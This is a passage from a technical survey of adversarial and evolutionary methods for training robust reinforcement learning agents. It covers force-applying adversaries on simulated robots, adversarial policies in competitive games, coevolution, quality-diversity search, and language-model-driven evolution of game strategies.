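Pinto, Davidson and colleagues introduced the modern form of the method in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They wanted robots trained in simulation to keep working when the physics changed. Many errors in a simulator are equivalent to forces it leaves out. For example, if a real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference acts on a foot like an extra push against its motion. They therefore trained an adversary to push the robot where it was weakest, instead of listing every quantity that might be wrong. The idea has roots in control theory, which had long treated nature as an opponent, and Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya had brought it into reinforcement learning in 2005.

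The adversary could push only at points the researchers had chosen: the foot of a one-legged hopper, both feet of a two-legged walker, the torso and feet of a "half-cheetah", the middle of a swimmer, and the middle of a pole balanced on a cart. They also capped its force. Training then alternated:

1. Both networks start with random weights.
2. The adversary's weights stay frozen while the learner plays batches of episodes and updates to raise its return.
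3. The learner's weights stay frozen while the adversary does the same to lower that return.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, 100 times for the pole and 500 times for the other robots.

The trained adversaries applied forces in ways that made physical sense. When the cart was moving fast, its adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further and risked running out of track. The hopper's adversary pushed the hopper upwards while its foot was on the ground, which reduced the foot's grip.

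Pinto and colleagues trained 50 learners per robot with each method. The best ones earned the following average returns with no adversary present:

| | pole | half-cheetah | swimmer | hopper | walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 1000 | 5093 | 358 | 3614 | 5418 |
| training with an adversary | 1000 | 5444 | 354 | 3590 | 5854 |

Adversarial training barely reduced return under normal conditions, and it raised return for two robots. The adversarially trained learners also kept more of their return when the robot's mass or the floor's friction changed.

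The researchers also froze each finished learner and trained a new adversary against it. The adversarially trained learners again did better than the comparison group. But the new adversaries pushed at the same points as the old ones, and the comparison learners had never been pushed during training. The result shows that training with pushes helps learners withstand them, but it leaves open whether a trained adversary provides better practice than random pushes.

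Later results with a single adversary were weaker. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) let the adversary add its own signal, at up to a quarter of full strength, to every motor command, instead of giving it hand-picked targets. On robots with altered mass and friction, the hopper's average return fell from 1182 when trained without an adversary to 1094 with one, and the returns of the half-cheetah and a four-legged "ant" changed by about 1% or less. In a second set of tests, where friction varied across body parts, training with the adversary nearly doubled the hopper's return, from 472 to 913, but raised the ant's by only 10% and the half-cheetah's by 1%. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the 2017 results were better because the push points were carefully chosen. If so, much of the robustness came from the designers' knowledge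 of where walking robots are weak.

### Training against a full opponent policy

In a competitive game, the adversary can be a complete player with its own body and goals. Gleave and colleagues, whose blocker beat a trained runner without standing up, studied the attack separately from the defence. They first froze the learner, or victim, and trained an adversary that could play against it any number of times but had no access to its weights.

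The victims were strong by the usual standards. Other researchers had trained them for 680 to 1,360 million time steps against past versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, about eight hours on four processor cores, and received a reward only at the end of each episode.

The adversaries' strategies depended on the rules. In a penalty shoot-out, as in the blocking game, the adversary never stood up. In sumo wrestling a player that falls loses at once, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims the kneeling adversary won 62% and 45% of episodes, fewer than ordinary opponents did. The attack was much less effective when four-legged robots wrestled instead of humanoids. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having fewer joint positions with which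 to influence the victim's observations, 15 for the four-legged body compared with 24 for the humanoid. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't show which difference weakened the attack.

The researchers also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks. A statistical model fitted to activity from normal matches assigned very low probability to the activity during an attack, slightly lower than to the activity caused by an opponent moving at random. The adversaries had apparently found body positions that produced network states that training had never covered.

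The obvious defence is to train the runner further against the blocker that beats it. This cut that blocker's win rate from nearly 90% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. A second runner trained against either the adversarial or the ordinary blocker, chosen at random each episode. It resisted the adversary just as well and lost less of its ability against the ordinary blocker, which still won 57% of episodes, about ten points more than before the extra training.

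The researchers then attacked the retrained runners in the same way. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. They lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the first adversary had made it fall without touching it. Gleave and colleagues find this encouraging because retraining seems to have stopped attacks that work purely by confusing the runner, and they suggest that many more rounds might protect against a wide range of adversaries. However, one round did not improve the runner's maximin performance, meaning its return against the worst known opponent.

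### What goes wrong inside the loop

The following example, which adds numbers to an illustration by Vinitsky and colleagues, shows several of these failures. The learner controls a robot walking east and chooses a sideways force $x$. The adversary chooses a wind $w$ of either $+1$ or $-1$, and the learner's return is $-(x+w)^2$. Against a steady wind of $+1$, the learner's best choice is $x=-1$, which earns 0. The adversary then switches to $-1$, and the learner's return drops to $-4$. The learner moves to $x=+1$, and the adversary switches back. If each side trains until it has a best response, the cycle never ends.

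The maximin choice is $x=0$, which earns $-1$ in either wind. The learner will settle there only if it meets both winds equally often, but an adversary with one fixed policy produces only one of them. An adversary that picks a new direction at random at every time step doesn't help much, because its gusts cancel out over a whole walk. The learner needs to meet a wind that blows from the same side for the whole episode, without being able to predict which side, and the usual policy networks cannot represent such a mixture.

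Vinitsky and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulated robots. Each learner scored well against the adversary it had trained with but very badly against adversaries with the same powers from other random seeds. They addressed this by training against several adversaries at once, which a later section covers. Training can be unstable even on simple tasks. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites a proof that the method of Pinto and colleagues can fail to converge in linear-quadratic problems, which are among the simplest in control theory. In these problems, forces have proportional effects and the penalty grows with the square of the error.

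An adversary can also be too strong. Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces make learning unstable, and that with enough force an adversary can always prevent success. Dennis and colleagues later saw this happen with their hopping robot. The usual remedy is to cap the adversary's strength. This works, but someone has to choose the cap, and the learner gets no practice against anything stronger. Another remedy is to train the learner alone first, so that it has some skill when the attacks begin. This requires extra training and doesn't change the adversary's final strength.

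A weak adversary is hard to notice because the learner's training score depends on both of them. A high score may mean that the learner is robust or that the adversary is poor, and a low score may mean that the adversary is strong or that the learner is bad. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore chose their training settings by performance on separate tasks with altered physics. This avoids the ambiguity, but it requires designers to anticipate some of the variation that the adversary was supposed to find.

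Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, changed the adversary's reward instead. They argue that an adversary rewarded only with the negative of the learner's return may stop improving, and that the learner then overfits to its weak attacks. Their adversary receives a separate reward for safety failures, such as falls, which someone has to define. It trains to maximize its own expected reward minus the learner's. The game is then no longer zero-sum, so the theory that its equilibrium gives the learner the best worst-case return no longer applies.

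The same group worked on over-cautious learners. Their adversary corrupts both the robot's sensor readings and its motor commands. If it does so at every step, the robot can recognise that it is under attack and adopt a defensive way of moving, without repairing any particular weakness. The researchers therefore let the adversary decide at each step whether to attack ($b_t = 1$) or not ($b_t = 0$), and charged it $\lambda$ for every attack:

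$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \hat{R}_t\right] - \lambda \sum_t b_t$$

Here $\hat{R}_t$ is the adversary's reward for doing damage. The penalty encourages the adversary to attack only when the robot is vulnerable, such as at an awkward point in a stride. If $\lambda$ is too high, the adversary hardly attacks, and if $\lambda$ is too low, it goes back to attacking constantly.

Training against an adversary can lower an agent's performance when no adversary is present. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) compared teams of agents in a food-gathering game. Without an attack, ordinary training had a normalized score of 0.97, while three methods that train against reward-minimising adversaries scored between 0.59 and 0.79. In two StarCraft battles, however, the same three methods each won at least 94% of unattacked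 games.

### Uncertainty about who the adversary is

Kazari and Dán consider a cooperative team in which one member may have been hacked or may have broken down. The others don't know which member it is, or what it is trying to do. Preparing for the worst case alone is a poor fit, because a faulty teammate rarely behaves like one that is trying to do as much damage as possible. Their method, BATPAL, trains one team against adversaries of graded severity. It measures severity by the damage an adversary $\rho$ does to a reference team $\pi_0$ that has had only ordinary training:

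$$\eta(\rho) = \frac{V_{\max} - V(\pi_0, \rho)}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}$$

$V_{\max}$ is the reference team's return with no adversary, and $V_{\min}$ is its return with the most damaging one. Severity runs from 0 to 1, and the main experiments divide this range into four equal bands. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Each round draws a situation at random: either no adversary, or a particular team member replaced by an adversary from a particular band.
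2. That band's adversary plays with the current team and, separately, with the reference team. It updates to lower the current team's return while keeping the damage to the reference team inside its band.
3. A second network reads what each agent has observed so far and learns to estimate who the adversary is and how severe it is.
4. The team updates its policy, which receives this estimate as an input.

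The constraint in step 2 prevents all the adversaries from becoming copies of the most damaging one. Kazari and Dán proved that with $K$ bands, a policy trained for the worst adversary in band $k$ has a regret of at most $\frac{k}{K}(V_{\max} - V_{\min})$ against any adversary in that band, provided the agents can observe the full state. With four bands, this bound rises from a quarter of $V_{\max} - V_{\min}$ for the mildest band to all of it for the most severe, where dividing the adversaries into bands therefore doesn't improve the bound. The proof also covers only a policy trained for one band, whereas the actual team has to work out which band it is facing.

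BATPAL was tested against ten adversaries, three of which were new to every method in the comparison. One of the three minimized the team's return, and the other two balanced doing damage against looking normal, to different degrees. Each cell below gives the scores against these three in that order, as win rates for StarCraft and normalized returns for the rest.

| | BATPAL | best of three other robust methods | ordinary training | team trained against that adversary |
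|---|---|---|---|---|
| food gathering, 5 agents | 0.35 / 0.53 / 0.59 | 0.26 / 0.44 / 0.50 | 0.24 / 0.24 / 0.35 | 0.50 / 0.71 / 0.53 |
| covering landmarks, 3 agents | 0.81 / 0.67 / 0.72 | 0.66 / 0.51 / 0.62 | 0.53 / 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.83 / 0.77 / 0.73 |
| StarCraft, 5 agents | 0.72 / 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.35 / 0.27 / 0.74 | 0.00 / 0.10 / 0.38 | 0.75 / 0.83 / 0.90 |
| StarCraft, 10 agents | 0.89 / 0.82 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.78 / 0.86 | 0.46 / 0.47 / 0.42 | 0.87 / 0.90 / 0.96 |

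BATPAL performed best of the general-purpose methods in eleven of the twelve pairings, and it gave up no performance when there was no attack. Kazari and Dán describe its regret as almost zero, which is fair for the landmark game and the larger battle but not for the smaller battle. There, BATPAL won 52% of games against an adversary that a specially prepared team beat 83% of the time.

These adversaries had trained against frozen teammates, but Kazari and Dán do not report training a new adversary against each finished BATPAL team. The results are therefore evidence only about held-out adversaries.

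The method's performance depended heavily on its details. In the smaller StarCraft battle, removing the estimate of who was attacking lowered the win rate against the return-minimising adversary from 72% to 33%. Giving the team the true identity and severity instead of an estimate lowered it to 34%. Kazari and Dán's explanation is that severity doesn't determine how an adversary behaves, so the correct label can mislead a team that meets an unfamiliar attack. With three bands instead of four, the win rate was 16%.

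The researchers also trained a team against four fixed adversaries, built with the same general method as the three unseen ones. This team won 42% of games against the return-minimiser and 14% against the next adversary, compared with BATPAL's 52% against the latter. Training against varied opponents was evidently not enough, even when they varied in similar ways to the test opponents. In the landmark game, however, most of these variants performed much closer to the full method.

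Training took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 2.0 to 3.9 times for the other robust methods. Extending the method to several compromised agents is harder because the number of possible combinations of agents grows quickly. A version trained for three adversaries in the ten-agent battle won 32% of games when two agents minimized the team's return and none when three did. The other methods also won no games with three adversaries, and the battle may be unwinnable under that condition.

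### Adversaries that set the challenge

The adversary can also choose the learner's task without playing in it. In *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025), a teacher network takes the learner's recent results as input and assigns probabilities to a fixed list of tasks. Its reward is the negative of the learner's return. This resembles the adversarial prior of Villin and colleagues, but over tasks instead of partners.

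The teacher tends to drop tasks that the learner has mastered, and the learner then forgets them. Giving every task a minimum probability counters this. Without that minimum, only three of ten training runs on a set of grid-world puzzles converged on the easy tasks and one of ten on the medium ones, while success on the hard tasks stayed at about 20%. A bonus for spreading probability across tasks mattered most on the hard tasks, where success fell from 20% to 11% without it. Both measures make the learner practise tasks the teacher would not have chosen. A warm-up period, in which the learner tries every task before the teacher takes over, affected the speed of training but hardly changed the final scores.

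With all three in place, the learner solved 46% of the medium-difficulty puzzles, compared with 34% for the best competing algorithm. It solved 92% of the easy puzzles, fewer than several simpler methods did, and 20% of the hard ones, the same as a learner that followed a fixed easy-to-hard order. All these scores come from tasks the learner had trained on. The experiments included no unseen adversaries, so they provide evidence about training efficiency but little about robustness.

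*Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025) gives the adversary more freedom. Four defenders guard one end of a board with ten lanes, and an attacker sends units towards them, choosing each unit's lane, health, speed, damage, range and other attributes. Better attributes require more energy, and the amount rises steeply when a unit combines several. Hill argues that this keeps the attacker from creating impossible challenges, since it doesn't have enough energy for them. The energy requirements therefore also affect which attacks the defenders practise against.

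Hill trained both sides together for 500 episodes and repeated the experiment 100 times. The attacker learned to send one unit directly behind another, sometimes using a tough unit to shield a more dangerous one, and to attack both edges of the board at once. The defenders learned to spread out or to gather in one lane. Episodes lasted 83 steps on average, compared with 19 when both sides acted at random. The trained attacker placed one unit behind another about twenty times as often per step as the random one. These tactics remained rare when either side trained against a random opponent.

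Hill concludes that the process makes defenders robust and helps them generalize, but the experiments never measured this. Each team of trained defenders faced only the attacker it had trained against. Defenders trained against a random attacker survived for 216 steps against that same attacker, so the figure can't be compared with 83. The published curve of survival times, whose dips Hill attributes to newly discovered attacks, is an illustration, not a plot of data from a training run. The 100 runs produced 100 separately trained attackers, and pairing each team of defenders with an attacker from another run would have tested the claim without any further training.

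## Opponents produced by evolutionary search

An evolutionary generator finds difficult opponents by trial and selection instead of by gradients. It repeats four steps:

1. Encode each candidate opponent as a structure with separate parts, such as a list of timed actions, a program or the weights of a network.
2. Create new candidates by mutation, which alters part of one candidate, or by crossover, which combines parts of two.
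3. Have each candidate play against the learner, and score it by the damage it does.
4. Keep the highest-scoring candidates as parents of the next generation.

The learner can train by reinforcement learning between generations. In other designs it evolves too, and each side then serves as the other's generator.

### What evolution needs and what it costs

Gradient training of an adversary works because a small change to a network's weights usually makes a small change to its behaviour, so the algorithm can estimate which changes would help. Program code lacks this smoothness because changing one instruction may do nothing or may crash the program. An evolutionary search needs only a score at the end of a game, so it can handle programs, action schedules of any length, and simulators that return only a result.

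Evolutionary search needs many games. Reinforcement learning gets information from every time step, whereas an evolutionary search gets one score per game, and chance can make that score nearly worthless. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, evolved programs for a maritime capture-the-flag contest between teams of three. Scores from three games per opponent were almost unrelated to scores from 20 to 40 games (a rank correlation of 0.11, where 1 would mean the same order). Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, used 2 million simulated battles for each search run in an army game. In a card game, they averaged every score over 50 duels, so a single run took 4 million duels.

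### Competitive coevolution and its failures

Researchers in evolutionary computing studied adversarial training long before deep reinforcement learning existed. In 1990 Daniel Hillis evolved sorting procedures alongside test cases that evolved to make them fail. This method, in which two populations are scored against each other, is called competitive coevolution. As with a neural adversary, each side's score depends on its opponent, so researchers need separate tests of progress, such as tournaments between early and late generations.

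One common failure is cycling, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each generation beats the one before it but loses the ability to beat older ones. In 1997 Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a hall of fame, which stores the best member of every generation. New candidates play a sample of these old champions as well as current opponents, so they score lower if they lose to the old champions.

Rosin and Belew also proposed competitive fitness sharing, which protects candidates with rare skills. Each opponent is worth one point, split equally among all the candidates that beat it. Suppose five near-identical candidates each beat opponents 1, 2 and 3, while a sixth beats only opponent 4. If fitness is the number of wins, the sixth candidate comes last and probably dies out, leaving the population with no candidate that can beat opponent 4. Under sharing, each of the five scores $3 \times \frac{1}{5}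 = 0.6$ and the sixth scores 1.

A hall of fame gives every old champion equal weight. In 2003 Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack proposed the Nash memory, which stores a mixture of strategies, with a probability of playing each, chosen so that no stored strategy beats the mixture. When a new candidate beats the mixture, the algorithm recalculates it. In rock-paper-scissors, if the memory holds rock and the search finds paper, the mixture becomes pure paper and rock moves to a reserve. When the search then finds scissors, all three moves are available, so the new mixture plays each a third of the time and no candidate can beat it. Without the reserve, the mixture would become pure scissors and the cycle would continue. The reserve has a limited size, so in a large game the memory may still discard a strategy that is needed later.

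The other common failure is disengagement, where one side gets so far ahead that it wins every game. All the candidates on the losing side then have the same score, selection between them becomes random, and progress stops. John Cartlidge and Seth Bullock's remedy, reduced virulence, gives the highest score to opponents that win often but not always. It can also help to give losing candidates some credit for nearly winning, so that the better ones still score higher than the rest.

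### Attackers that disrupt part of a team

*Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ROMANCE, a method that combines evolutionary selection with gradient training. ROMANCE trains a cooperative team against attackers that can force a team member to act badly for one time step. An unlimited attacker would make any team fail, so each attacker can force at most $K$ actions per episode.

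The attacker decides only whom to attack and when. A fixed rule then forces the victim to take the action with the lowest value by the victim's own estimates. Yuan and colleagues proved that finding the best such attacker against a frozen team is an ordinary single-agent problem. The attacker observes the game and its remaining budget, chooses a victim or nobody, and receives the negative of the team's reward.

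Such attackers tend to spend their budget too early. ROMANCE discourages this by penalizing departures from a reference habit of rarely attacking, $p_{\text{ref}}$. The resulting policy chooses option $a$ in situation $s$ with probability proportional to

$$p_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of that option to the attacker, penalty included, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the habit. For example, if the reference habit attacks 5% of the time and spreads those attacks over five team members, each member starts at 1% and waiting at 95%. An attack on a given member becomes as likely as waiting only when it is worth $\lambda \ln 95$, or about $4.6\lambda$, more than waiting.

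ROMANCE maintains a set of attackers and repeatedly selects a group from it. This group trains against the current team, which then trains against the group. Selection then favours attackers that are both damaging and different from the rest. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises the attackers' training loss as two terms. One lowers the team's return, and the other rewards differences between attackers, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. ROMANCE is evolutionary mainly in how it selects attackers, since they improve by reinforcement learning instead of random mutation.

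In StarCraft battles, teams trained with ROMANCE were at least as robust as teams trained with other methods, including when the number of attacks differed from training. Papers still often compare against ROMANCE, for example *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Its attackers differ in which team members they attack and when, but they all force the same kind of mistake, so the team gets no practice with a member that misbehaves more subtly.

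### Opponents that follow a fixed schedule

A learner can win by exploiting a flaw in its opponent's network instead of playing well. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Curricular Learning* (Song, 2024) gives the example of four-legged "ant" robots in a sumo ring that learn to confuse their opponent by waving their legs instead of pushing it. These tricks are useless against an opponent without the same flaw. They also disrupt self-play, especially early in training, when opponents are easily confused.

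Song and Schneider (2025), in *Genetic Algorithm for Curriculum Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the GenOpt agent, an opponent that follows a schedule such as "action $a_0$ from time $t_0$, action $a_1$ from time $t_1$", regardless of what the learner does. The evolutionary search can lengthen or shorten this schedule.

GenOpt agents are part of a larger method called GEMS. Each scenario in GEMS has three parts: a number that selects either a stored past version of the learner or the GenOpt agent, the GenOpt agent's schedule, and settings for the environment. The schedule stays in the encoding even when a past version of the learner plays instead, so a later generation can bring it back. Crossover swaps segments between two scenarios, and mutation replaces a segment with one from a random scenario. The chance that scenario $\xi$ becomes a parent is proportional to

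$$\delta(\xi)\,\bigl(1 - G(\xi)\bigr)$$

where $\delta$ is estimated regret and $G$ is 1 if the learner won, 0 if it tied and −1 if it lost. A scenario the learner wins is never a parent, and a loss counts twice as much as a tie with the same regret. The scores come from the games the learner plays in training anyway, so the search needs no extra games.

Song tested GEMS in a round-robin between agents from six methods. Each cell gives the percentage of wins / ties / losses.

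| | GEMS | fictitious self-play | policy-space response oracles | self-play with a difficulty curriculum | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 72 / 3 / 25 | 59 / 1 / 39 | 56 / 1 / 42 | 31 / 0 / 69 | 21 / 0 / 79 |
| volleyball | 48 / 24 / 28 | 40 / 5 / 55 | 40 / 5 / 55 | 47 / 24 / 28 | 42 / 6 / 52 |
| air combat | 41 / 52 / 8 | 37 / 49 / 14 | 35 / 51 / 14 | 28 / 43 / 29 | 10 / 23 / 67 |
| ant sumo | 44 / 36 / 21 | 38 / 28 / 34 | 37 / 21 / 42 | 37 / 21 / 42 | 34 / 22 / 43 |
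| hidden target | 53 / 0 / 47 | 50 / 0 / 50 | 53 / 0 / 47 | 46 / 0 / 54 | 49 / 0 / 51 |

GEMS had a clear lead in Pong and ant sumo and a smaller one in air combat. In volleyball it practically tied with the difficulty curriculum, and in the game with a hidden target it tied with policy-space response oracles. Every method had the same number of learner steps, but this number did not include the extra games that some of the other methods need.

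The best evidence of transfer comes from ant sumo. OpenAI had published an agent for this game, trained by self-play with a hand-designed curriculum, and GEMS did not train against it. The GEMS agent won 50.9% of games against it, lost 37.2% and tied the rest. The test used a single held-out opponent. Song considered measuring exploitability impractical in games this complex, so the agents never faced an opponent trained to beat them specifically.

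In air combat, estimated regret was the less useful of the two factors in GEMS's selection rule. GEMS averaged a return of 139 against the other methods' agents. Dropping estimated regret from the rule lowered this to 128, a difference well within the variation between runs, while selecting on regret alone lowered it to −218. This is consistent with Rutherford and colleagues' finding that positive value loss, which GEMS uses to estimate regret, was too noisy to separate mastered levels from useful ones.

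### Evolving both sides while keeping variety

An ordinary evolutionary search tends to fill its population with copies of one successful design. MAP-Elites, an algorithm from 2015, prevents this by sorting candidates into cells according to their behaviour. Each candidate competes only with others in its cell, so a mediocre candidate survives if nothing else behaves like it, and later generations may improve on it.

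Most earlier uses of MAP-Elites in adversarial games evolved one side against fixed opponents. Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites, or GAME, the method of Anne and colleagues, alternates between the sides:

1. Freeze a group of players on one side, 100 of them in the army game.
2. Evolve players for the other side, with a separate set of cells for each frozen opponent.
3. Group the survivors by behaviour and take the best from each group.
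4. Freeze these players and switch sides.

To avoid defining "behaviour" by hand for each game, the researchers passed frames from a video of each match to CLIP, a neural network that turns images into lists of numbers. They treated matches with similar lists as showing similar behaviour.

In the army game, each side's soldiers follow an evolved decision tree. One of three runs of the main version produced an arms race. The share of Red trees that attacked the weakest enemy archer rose from 0% to 40% over 16 generations, while the share of Blue trees that healed archers rose from 1% to 30%. Neither tactic became common in the other two runs. A version that kept only one player per frozen opponent sometimes produced equally strong players, but its results varied more between runs, and by the last generations it found almost nothing new.

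In comparisons, evolving both sides worked better than evolving only one. In a wrestling game, soft robots score by being closer than their rival to the centre of a ring. Robots evolved against random opponents were slower, because extra speed does not improve the score against a slow rival, and they lost to robots from GAME, which evolves both sides.

In the card game *Hearthstone*, one-sided evolution optimised decks against a fixed starter deck. In a tournament between these decks and GAME's, GAME's were significantly stronger in seven of ten match-ups and not significantly different in the other three. The tournament may have favoured GAME because its decks had evolved against earlier versions of some of the decks they met there. Against the starter deck, GAME's best decks won by an average of 25.8 life points out of a possible 30, compared with 26.3 for decks evolved to beat that deck.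 GAME's broader training therefore only slightly reduced the winning margin against the fixed opponent.

In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, the group (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) found that choosing which players GAME freezes by their behaviour on video was hardly better than choosing at random. Two players can look different on video and still pose the same challenge. The new method has every surviving player face all the currently frozen opponents, then ranks those opponents by how hard they are for that player to beat. It treats survivors with the same ranking as the same challenge and keeps the best of each kind. This takes 50,000 games per generation, a third of the total. The researchers gave the older selection rule the same total number of games.

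They tried both rules in chasing games played by small neural networks. Scores run from 0 to 1, and 0.5 separates losses from wins. A cat that fails to catch the mouse still scores up to 0.5 for getting close, which should reduce the risk of disengagement. The table gives median scores over 20 runs against a pool of opponents from every version of the method.

| | cat | mouse | two pursuers | two evaders |
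|---|---|---|---|---|
| **best single player's win rate** | | | | |
| chosen by video behaviour | 42.0% | 85.2% | 37.5% | 90.6% |
| chosen by tournament | 56.7% | 87.4% | 48.0% | 91.9% |
| **highest worst-case score of any single player** | | | | |
| chosen by video behaviour | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| chosen by tournament | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| **group's best answer to its hardest opponent** | | | | |
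| chosen by video behaviour | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| chosen by tournament | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Better selection raised win rates, especially for the chasing side, but hardly changed worst-case scores. The maximin return over the opponent pool stayed below 0.5, so even the most robust player lost to at least one opponent. With tournament selection, the typical run produced a population that contained a winning player for each opponent, but choosing that player required knowing the opponent in advance. Evolving for variety can thus give a learner a wide range of training opponents without making any one of them robust. The games or the small size of the networks may partly explain this limit.

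### Language models that write the opponents

Random mutation rarely works on programs because most random edits break them. A language model that has learned from human code can suggest edits that are much more likely to produce a program that runs. In Digital Red Queen, Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, a short manual for the assembly language of Core War and asked it either to write a new warrior or to improve an existing one. MAP-Elites then sorted the results by how many parallel processes each warrior started and how much memory it reached. The search did worse when they removed this sorting, especially in later rounds.

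Without the evolutionary search, the language model wrote weak Core War warriors. A warrior it wrote in one attempt beat 1.7% of human-written warriors on average, whereas the evolved specialists described earlier each beat or tied 27.9% on average.

The full algorithm is meant to produce generalists by making each new warrior beat the earlier champions, which never change. All of them fight in the same simulated memory. At each of $T$ time steps, the surviving warriors share $N/T$ points equally, where $N$ is the number that entered. A warrior therefore gains by staying alive and by killing others early. In a two-way fight, for example, a warrior that kills its rival halfway through earns 1.5 points and the rival earns 0.5. If both survive to the end, each earns 1.

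Kumar and colleagues ran this process from 96 different human-written starting warriors. After each round they tested the new champion one-on-one against 317 human-written warriors and recorded its generality, the share it beat or tied. The specialists are equivalent to one round of the algorithm, so their 27.9%, measured on a similar set of 294, is a rough starting point. The paper plots average generality rising over the rounds, both when warriors had to beat only the last champion and when they had to beat a longer history. The strongest warrior it describes in detail beat 80.1% of the human-written programs and beat or tied 84.5%. The researchers picked that warrior as an example of a good one, so its scores indicate what the process can reach rather than what a typical run achieves.

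This is unusually clean evidence of transfer, because each run used at most one human-written program in training and people wrote the test programs without knowing about the evolved ones. They therefore couldn't have designed the test programs to exploit the champions.

Champions from separate runs also became more alike in which human warriors they beat, though their code stayed as varied as before. The effect was weak and visible only across many runs. It suggests a limit on Digital Red Queen as a source of training opponents, because running it again from a new starting point may produce different code but increasingly similar challenges.

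Li and colleagues applied a related method, FAMOU, to the capture-the-flag contest. A language model rewrote complete strategies of 500 to 1,700 lines of Python, starting from four written by hand. FAMOU adds three mechanisms to this basic search:

- Each new champion joins the pool of opponents that later candidates must beat, as in a hall of fame.
- The opponent that the champion handles worst has its weight in the score doubled, and the other weights shrink to compensate. With five equally weighted opponents, its weight rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and each of the others falls to 0.15. This has much the same effect as the adversarial prior of Villin and colleagues.
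- Promising candidates play 20 games per opponent instead of three before one can become champion.

After 400 rounds, the researchers tested the strategies against five opponents used in training and five held-out ones, all fixed programs. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model, FAMOU's strategies won 74% of games against the training opponents and 62% against the held-out ones. Strategies from ShinkaEvolve, a code-evolution system with a fixed set of opponents, won 78% against the training opponents but only 34% against the held-out ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the win rates against held-out opponents were 53% for FAMOU and 34% for ShinkaEvolve. In a 2026 competition against other teams' entries, FAMOU's strategy placed first on physical hardware and third in simulation.

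It is less clear that the growing opponent pool caused the improvement. Li and colleagues removed the mechanisms one at a time, with a single run for each version. Removing the 20-game evaluations lowered the combined score for wins and margins from 0.521 to 0.385. Removing the growing pool lowered it only to 0.450, a drop that was not statistically significant. Removing all the mechanisms gave 0.432, which is better than removing the 20-game evaluations alone. Single runs of a noisy process can easily produce such a pattern. In the comparison with ShinkaEvolve, both systems had the same number of rounds, but FAMOU played more games in each, so some of its advantage may come from measuring candidates more carefully.

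### Evolved and gradient-trained opponents compared

Few studies compare evolved opponents directly with gradient-trained ones. The closest comparison is another of Song's air-combat tests, which removed the GenOpt agents from GEMS. GEMS still chose scenarios by evolutionary search, but every opponent was a past version of the gradient-trained learner. The average return fell from 139 to −214.

This drop may have a different cause from the one that motivated GenOpt. Song also replaced the evolved schedules with an opponent that takes no action. The learner can't provoke that opponent either, yet the return was −243, so being impossible to provoke was not enough in this game. The evolved schedules probably helped because they could fly. Early in training, past versions of the learner tend to crash, as does an aircraft that nobody steers, while an evolved schedule can circle close by and give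 the learner something to chase. The advantage could be much smaller in games where an untrained opponent is less helpless.

Song made a broader comparison with adversaries of the kind Pinto and colleagues introduced. In this comparison, the evolutionary search changed the environment, such as an obstacle course or a motor failure, instead of an opponent. The table gives the percentage of test scenarios in which the trained agent failed.

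| | BipedalWalker Hardcore | BipedalWalker System | Lunar Lander | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 10.2 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 13.0 |
| adversary of Pinto and colleagues | 91.3 | 6.0 | 73.6 | 79.0 | 85.6 |
| adversary that only sometimes takes control | 11.2 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 12.5 |
| evolved scenarios | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 7.3 |

Evolved scenarios gave the lowest failure rate on every task. Their very large lead over the adversary of Pinto and colleagues is probably misleading, because the hopper in Pinto and colleagues' own experiments lost almost no performance under normal conditions. The adversary in these tests was probably too strong for the learner, since the milder one in the third row gave much better results. The tests also favoured evolution because it searched over the same kinds of scenario that they contained, while the neural adversaries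 applied a different kind of disturbance.

On the hardest walking task, Song also tested whether difficulty alone explains the benefit of evolved scenarios. An agent trained on randomly chosen scenarios in which it had failed went on to fail 24.5% of tests, compared with 10.2% after ordinary training and 4.0% after training on evolved scenarios. Evolution without crossover led to a failure rate of 17.6%. Crossover produces scenarios that share parts, and Song's explanation is that a skill learned in one carries over to the next. On this account, a generator that looks only for the learner's failures can make the learner worse, whether it searches by evolution or by gradients.

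## Keeping a population of opponents and choosing whom to face

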